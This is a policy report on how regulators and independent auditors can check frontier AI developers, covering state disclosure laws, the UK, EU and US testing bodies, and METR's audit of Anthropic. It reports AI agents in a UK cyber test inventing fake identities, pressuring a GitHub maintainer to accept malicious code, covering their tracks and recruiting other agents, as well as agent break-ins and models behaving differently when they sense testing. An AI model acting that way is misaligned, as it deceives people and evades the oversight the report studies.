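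Officials also need the skill to use what they receive. The agencies that take the reports in California and Illinois mainly deal with emergencies such as fires and floods, and New York's department supervises banks and insurers. New York charges large developers for the cost of its new office, which should help with hiring. But even an expert could use a one-paragraph statement for little more than deciding whom to call.

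### Employees who can go around the company

A developer's reports contain only what its managers know and decide to include. Employees can tell the state what the reports leave out, and SB 53 forbids companies from preventing or punishing this. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that speaking up was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

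These protections cover only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who finds evidence of danger in a log while fixing something else is probably not covered, and neither is a contractor who builds test environments. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it protects them for reporting violations of law. As the Hugging Face case showed, a model can do something alarming without its developer breaking SB 53.

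Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger, even if it breaks no law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to deal with it. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own reports, is not one of these recipients, so an official there may read a reassuring summary without knowing that the Attorney General has a complaint about the same model. The Attorney General can pass complaints on but does not have to.

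Large developers also have to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform directors about the reports every quarter. These requirements could help warnings like the one at OpenAI to spread. But the process would have been slow. A concern raised in late May, when the team noticed the problem, might not have reached the directors until the end of June, less than two weeks before the break-in.

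The Illinois law uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee. None of the ten section headings in New York's act mentions whistleblowers, but workers there may be better protected. The state's general labour law covers current and former employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial danger to public safety.

### What a false statement costs

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In theory, this could make developers' statements useful as evidence, because a company that would face heavy penalties for lying is easier to believe.

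SB 53's fines are too small to deter false statements on their own. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. A developer that stood to gain $300 million from a false statement would not be deterred by a $1 million fine, even if it was certain to be caught. The state would have to prove 300 separate violations to cancel out the gain. The EU can fine developers for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

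The ban on misleading statements would also be hard to apply to the kind of fault outsiders have found in risk reports. An Attorney General could call Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" misleading because it left out the company's doubts, but Anthropic could reply that the phrase was accurate and reasonable. Without METR's review, officials would not have known there was anything to investigate. Investors may be a stronger deterrent, at least for developers that sell shares to the public, because they can sue over misleading statements and claim far more than $1 million.

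### Costs, rivals and sharing between states

Perault and Ramaswamy argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that many state AI bills require complex, costly procedures and impose costs on other states that far outweigh the local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Thierer warns Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* of a confusing patchwork of state laws, as states consider more than 1,000 AI bills.

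The objection is weaker against these laws than against state AI rules in general. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. If compliance takes 20 people at $300,000 each, it costs 1.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.03% for one with $20 billion. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties.

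The three state laws differ only slightly so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. A developer that prepares one incident report within 72 hours can send nearly the same text to all three states, although Illinois also requires an audit. SB 53 lets California accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule, so Congress could simplify reporting by passing one. For now, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

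A more serious drawback of disclosure is that it can help a developer's rivals. Confidential filing mostly solves this problem, and all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. But confidentiality also keeps the reports from researchers who might spot an error and from other states where the same model is in use.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start this because its act lets the new office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's provision on sharing documents with other authorities covers incident reports and employees' complaints but does not mention the summaries. Officials who compared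 filings could notice if a company had described an incident differently to two states or reported it to only one. But New York would first have to check that the receiving state could keep the documents secret, because New York's exemption from public-records requests does not bind another state's courts.

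## Can governments test frontier models for themselves?

California, New York and Illinois rely on what developers write about their models. Three public bodies can, at least in principle, test the models themselves: Britain's AI Security Institute, the American centre (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. The British institute has a strong record of testing but needs the companies' permission. The EU office has a legal right to test but could not enforce it until August 2026.

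### Money, staff and powers

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million in 2025 | $10 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About 33 at most, if each costs $300,000 | Over 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Right to demand access to a model | None | None | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model |
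| Power to stop a release | None | None of its own | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Bloomberg calls the British institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). In 2025 the institute had priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. These resources help it study models whose weights anyone can download, but an unreleased commercial model normally stays on its developer's servers, and testers send it tasks over a connection the developer can close.

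### How Britain tested Mythos 5

On 25 July 2026 the institute began a routine test of several models' hacking skills. It published the results on 4 August, and the Chinese business outlet Yicai summarised them in 吕 (2026), *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*. The testers ran the models 122 times on two kinds of cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks. They deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the developers' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't turn these filters off.

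In 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, agents did things on the live internet that nobody had authorised. The institute counted 19 incidents, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It researched the people who review changes to the project, invented several online identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. Agents also sent files to real people and tried to persuade them to run malicious code. One left a public message for other agents working on the same task, offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its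 accounts.

The institute had never seen such clear signs of autonomy and deception in the real world from a model that had not been prompted to show them, but it accepted that its own setup had contributed. The testers had allowed internet access, so no model escaped. The tested versions also lacked filters that the public versions have. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's model would misbehave. The test also exposed real people to an attack, so a government's testing can harm outsiders just as a company's can.

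The testers could count what the agents did without relying on the companies' word, but they needed more help to explain that behavior. Anthropic responded that it was reviewing records of Claude's reasoning to find out how the model had understood its situation, but by September it had not assessed the transcripts from this test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both sides found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. In October they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Researchers could investigate this by comparing copies of a newer model from before and after the relevant training, or by weakening the model's internal signs that it is in a test and seeing whether it behaves worse. Both methods need material that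 Anthropic holds, so although the institute ran the test itself, it depends on the company to answer this question.

### What voluntary access was worth

Anthropic launched the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, four weeks after the institute published its results. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic had let similar American organisations test the model before release but not the British institute. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. According to Ruberry, the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

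Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

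The White House's request might explain the first refusal too, if officials had made it privately before September. In June the US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, so the company had good reason to keep officials happy. Martino Lena says the reason could be good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or a mixture. Like the regulator in Dye's model, the institute can't tell whether the company is hiding a bad result. A refusal would be a warning if the company wanted to avoid another embarrassing test, but it wouldn't be evidence about the model if the company was responding to political pressure.

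On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

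In July, voluntary access produced some of the best public evidence about Mythos 5. But the institute did not test the model's direct successor, Mythos 5.1, before its release, even though this was the release for which it had the most obvious follow-up questions. A British law could strengthen the institute's position by requiring access to models on sale in Britain, but it might not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to approved partners.

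### What the EU can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, powers that Britain lacks.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The information under Article 91 must be insufficient, or the aim must be to investigate a systemic risk |
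| 93 | Tell a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk needs an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |

A developer that refuses access under Article 92 faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. This makes the EU's access much harder to withdraw than Britain's. But to check compliance, the office has to start with the developer's own documents, which are likely to influence what it decides to test. The office can also test a model after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns it about a systemic risk. It can hire outside experts, which should help it test before it has built a large team of its own.

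The Commission may soon make its first major use of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over this kind of testing because of the Act's exemption for research.

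The exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. OpenAI could rely on it for the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) identifies the other model involved as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on sale, OpenAI would have a weaker case for claiming the exemption for it.

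The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory by accident doesn't fit that definition well, though the Commission could argue that it does because the agent reached Hugging Face's real servers.

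The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A developer with such a model on the market might therefore be accountable for how it tests the next one. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the office would have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones over the tests in which the 2026 incidents happened.

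Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier labs would go further than Article 92, which provides for access to a model but doesn't mention a company's offices. Most of those offices are in California, where Commission officials have no authority. Unless the companies volunteered, the EU would probably need a new law and American consent. The White House's attitude to British testers suggests consent would be hard to get. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators could let EU teams in, but they would again be there by permission.

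### American approval without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 said that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls and the administration's other steps since April add up to a licensing system in practice. It points out that experts across the political spectrum agree.

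Officials might have had good technical reasons for the controls, but outsiders could not judge them. Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Public bodies that test or restrict a model without explaining why can thus leave outsiders with evidence they cannot check, just as developers do.

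Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let American officials review their models before release. By September, leading developers had also voluntarily committed to giving outsiders more insight into how they develop frontier models. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) welcomed these commitments in a letter to Senate leaders, but warned that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". It wanted mandatory, independent evaluation of models both before companies used them internally and before release.

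The threat of export controls gives the American centre leverage beyond its legal powers, because a company that refuses a review risks losing its foreign customers. That leverage depends on the administration in office. It is also weak when a company never intends to sell the model, because an export ban would cost the company little.

### The bills in Congress

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators negotiating a frontier AI bill in September wanted to let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They disagreed about who should test the models. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender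 (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that had become the main proposals by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
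|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government controls releases | A developer needs approval for each release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | It can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

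Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. This would be an improvement even without stricter tests, because a company could see what it had to prove and appeal if it lost.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce regulators' dependence on developers. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, promising fines and emergency powers so that safety "never depends on a company's promise", in Jacobs' words (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before internal use, which neither the British institute nor the American centre can now require. The discussion draft would also let the American centre make companies set, and keep to, limits on how fast their models improve. To enforce such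 a limit, officials would need to measure the speed of improvement themselves. Evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to see the kind of evidence that the company removed from METR's November assessment and refused to give Byrne's committee.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If models' time horizons kept doubling every 129 days, they would grow about 19-fold over those 18 months. A shorter delay would give the centre less time to hire and train evaluators, so it would help if Congress funded the hiring before the duties begin.

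A June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have established the American centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July instead gave the main role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill gives this official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of private verifiers, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would do this work.

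The July bill was much broader than California's law in one respect. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would very likely have qualified.

Developers are also trying to influence the outcome. OpenAI has asked Congress for common testing protocols and a mandatory alignment test before deployment. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder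 than it is now.

### Is a small testing body enough?

The pessimistic view is that governments will never catch up. At the Broadband Breakfast event, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only those who can afford tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. Pay is also a problem, since the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 in 2025 and experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. Skills also go out of date quickly, as the institute found when newer models began to make good use of much larger token budgets.

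The cost of computing is probably the smallest of these problems, at least for occasional tests. If each of the 122 runs in the July test had used 50 million tokens, at $10 per million, the test would have cost about $61,000. Frazier's example, an outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in, used $400,000 of computing credits. That is 4% of the American centre's budget, so the centre could afford a few investigations of that size each year but not one for every release.

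Staffing is harder, mainly because releases don't arrive at regular intervals. If five developers each released six models a year and a team of five people needed four weeks to test each one, three teams would be just enough for the average of 2.3 releases every four weeks. But if releases came at random, they would outnumber the teams in about 20% of four-week periods. With five teams, that would fall to 3%. Those 25 people would cost $7.5 million a year at $300,000 each, which even the American centre could afford if it did little else. But the same 25 people could not also follow internal models that change every week, or test for every serious risk.

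The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a proposal to make the American centre test every frontier model before release. A developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the centre's capacity. But the institute notes that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

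The case for a smaller body is that it doesn't have to test everything. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, four of them false. A regulator that repeats eight of the tests, chosen at random, has a 61% chance of including at least one of the four. If the developer chooses the eight, the chance could be zero. Random checks would therefore deter routine exaggeration while repeating only a fifth of the tests. They work much less well against a single crucial falsehood, which eight random checks would include only 20% of the time. They also do little about a result that the developer reported honestly after a weak test, unless the regulator's testers try harder than the developer did to bring out the model's abilities.

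Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. The July test found misconduct easily because it appeared in 8% of runs. If a model did something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a test with 122 runs would miss it 89% of the time. A small test can therefore reveal that a model is dangerous, but finding no problems usually isn't enough to show that the model is safe.

A modest team seems able to catch false reports and common dangerous behaviour if it can choose its tests and the company can't refuse them. The British institute already has much of the skill but lacks the right of access, so a law would probably help it more than another £66 million would. The American centre needs both. The EU office has the right of access for models the Act covers, and its first investigations should show whether it has enough staff to use that right.

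None of them could approve every model with confidence, so a law that requires testing must also specify what happens when the testers run out of time. If the model can go on sale by default, developers gain from submitting it when the testers are busiest. If it can't, a short-staffed agency would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. As a compromise, the law could let the developer release the model to a limited number of customers, with the safeguards the testers asked for, until the testing is finished.

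## What can independent researchers and auditors add?

Like governments, independent researchers and auditors examine frontier models from the outside. University researchers test public models through ordinary accounts, and in August 2026 staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began working with Anthropic's internal data. How much any outsider can find out depends mainly on what the developer lets them see.

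### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for much of the current debate. An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the numbers inside the model. White-box access adds a full view of them and the ability to train the model further. Auditors may also get information from outside the model, such as documents and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only answers can easily miss failures they didn't think to look for, and will struggle to trace a failure to its cause.

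| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's account | What the public can get the model to do | What it can do without its filters |
| Black-box, before release | Many dangerous abilities, especially if the developer turns off refusals | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
| Grey-box | How likely the model is to give an answer it rarely gives | Whether retraining would change the result |
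| White-box | Whether extra training brings out abilities that seemed absent | Often, why the model acts as it does |
| Documents, logs and staff | What the company knew, tried and decided | Anything nobody recorded or remembers |

If a model names a dangerous chemical in one of every 10,000 answers to some question, a tester who can only read the answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the chemical named at least once. If the tester could also see the probability of each possible word, a few queries might be enough.

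Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators also need information about the model and enough time. They propose three overall levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, the middle level is for large jumps in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information suits a model whose release depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, so shared levels would at least let officials see what an evaluator lacked. Evaluators often have very little time. The British institute and another evaluator, Apollo Research, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a single METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

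Research since 2024 supports Casper and colleagues most clearly on hidden abilities. Che and colleagues (2025) tested methods that are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and undid even the best of them with 16 steps of extra training. A black-box tester, who can only send the model questions, could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The finding matters most for models whose weights are public or might be stolen, since people with only black-box access can't retrain the model. The support is weaker on models' motives, because Anthropic could not determine why Claude Mythos 5 behaved as it did, even with access to the weights.

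*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing in part that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee now looks doubtful. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost one way of noticing the problem.

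More access also brings risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could leak details of a model's safeguards or carry know-how from one company to another. They think the usual precautions can manage these risks. For example, a developer can let evaluators work on a model's internals through an interface without giving them a copy of the weights.

A large pile of documents isn't much use by itself either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

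### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic

METR had plenty of access to people when it assessed how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic hosted METR's team from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the team's combined time equalled roughly two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

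Brinsa notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to. The most detailed outside study of a developer's progress relied instead on records and people who could explain them. Access to a company helps answer different questions from access to a model, and a regulator that negotiated only for model access would have missed the question this study addressed.

METR published its results on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the result. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

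| Evidence | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Anthropic's scores on the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, which is one reason the third row is wider. METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Anthropic also had a period of fairly slow progress before late 2025, which would make any later rise look larger.

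METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate went from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2, so without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but far less sure of the 80% figure. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

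In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, but they are consistent with its estimate. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole job goes about twice as fast. For example, researchers can set up an experiment in an afternoon but still have to wait for the training run.

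Most people heard only the main figure. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary omits that this figure applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far those gains carry over to more open-ended work.

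### What METR could not show

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report was published under the same terms.

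A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which it later repeated to Byrne's committee, was that the material could help other developers go faster.

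These November terms are better than the ones Jurkovic and colleagues had two weeks earlier, when Anthropic could have blocked their review. But they still look broader than the principle Amodei set out in September, which was that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding for being unfavourable. The phrase "any non-public information" in the November terms covers nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to learn. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic kept to the narrower principle without seeing the redacted text.

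Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. That goes too far, since METR published a finding that Anthropic's August report had played down. But the warning is fair, because the next finding might be harder to state if the evidence for it is redacted.

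The redactions in the November assessment mattered more than they would have in a simple measurement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty. Cotra distinguishes these two kinds of trust in her personal essay. She thinks outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to rely as little as possible on their judgement of hard scientific questions.

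### Why believe the evaluator?

Anyone outside Anthropic who now believes that its progress has doubled relies on METR, which relied on Anthropic for its data. METR therefore adds a link to Hardwig's chain of trust. This is still an improvement if METR has fewer reasons than Anthropic to mislead and is more likely to be caught if it does.

Money is the most obvious reason an auditor might mislead. METR gets most of its income from donations and takes no funding from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from those companies, including on the November assessment, and a developer could make its work much more expensive by ending that arrangement. METR therefore isn't completely financially independent of the companies, although it is much more independent than an auditor paid by its client.

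The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a sample of their measurements repeated by others. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed the auditors' terms of work and did not require more honest auditors. But it changed several terms at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pay. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a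 judgement about an AI model.

METR's terms still leave it dependent on being invited back, and it acknowledged in its report that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Suppose a company declines to renew 20% of its tough evaluators after each review and 5% of its mild ones. If it began with equal numbers of both, 70% of those left after five reviews would be mild, even if none of them had ever softened a report. A law giving evaluators a right of access would remove this effect, as would letting a regulator choose them.

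Anthropic could also decline particular requests. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this publicly, which is useful, but a company can still limit an assessment by choosing the questions, even if the evaluator answers every permitted question honestly.

Working closely with a developer's staff can compromise auditors' independence. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Edwards calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo says auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

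Using several evaluators should help with this kind of bias. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But extra evaluators add less if they all see the same files. Suppose a company has 100 faults, of which 25 left no trace in the records it shares, and each evaluator finds 80% of the rest. One evaluator would find 60 faults, and three working separately would find about 74 between them. Finding the other 25 would require a different kind of access, however many evaluators the company used.

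Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture may be the hardest case for that standard. In December 2025 it announced a business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, which gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation that METR lacks.

People have less need to trust an evaluator when others can repeat its work. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which ones are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She cites METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment could not do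 the same. Charnock and colleagues add that repeating a test requires lasting access to the same version of a model, and companies often replace versions within months.

An evaluator's finding can also be easy to confirm even when it came from private access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems. METR has not verified this, but could do so by repeating the same attacks.

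### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a model through an ordinary account without an invitation from its developer. But developers' terms of use forbid many of the things a safety tester needs to do, such as trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon. A developer that notices such testing may close the account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts for this testing (a technical safe harbor). One way to protect accounts might be to let universities or nonprofits vouch for applicants. Researchers need both protections because they can't do much without an account, even if they're safe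 from lawsuits. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The proposal has had partial success. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. Since 2022 American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security research as hacking, but it was written for security flaws and may not cover testing a model for deception. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt for AI research.

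The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest in protecting independent evaluators. Developers that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those who test responsibly, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But this covers only evaluators the developer has accepted under its own published criteria. A researcher without that acceptance is in much the same position as in 2024. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but not outsiders.

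This gap would be easy to close, and the Volkswagen case suggests it is worth closing, because the researchers who measured the cars' emissions on the road did not need Volkswagen's consent. A safe harbour would not help anyone test an unreleased model, however, and developers would need a way to tell researchers from criminals posing as researchers, such as having tests registered with a university beforehand.

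### The argument over who should audit

Some people who want outside auditors object to the existing ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

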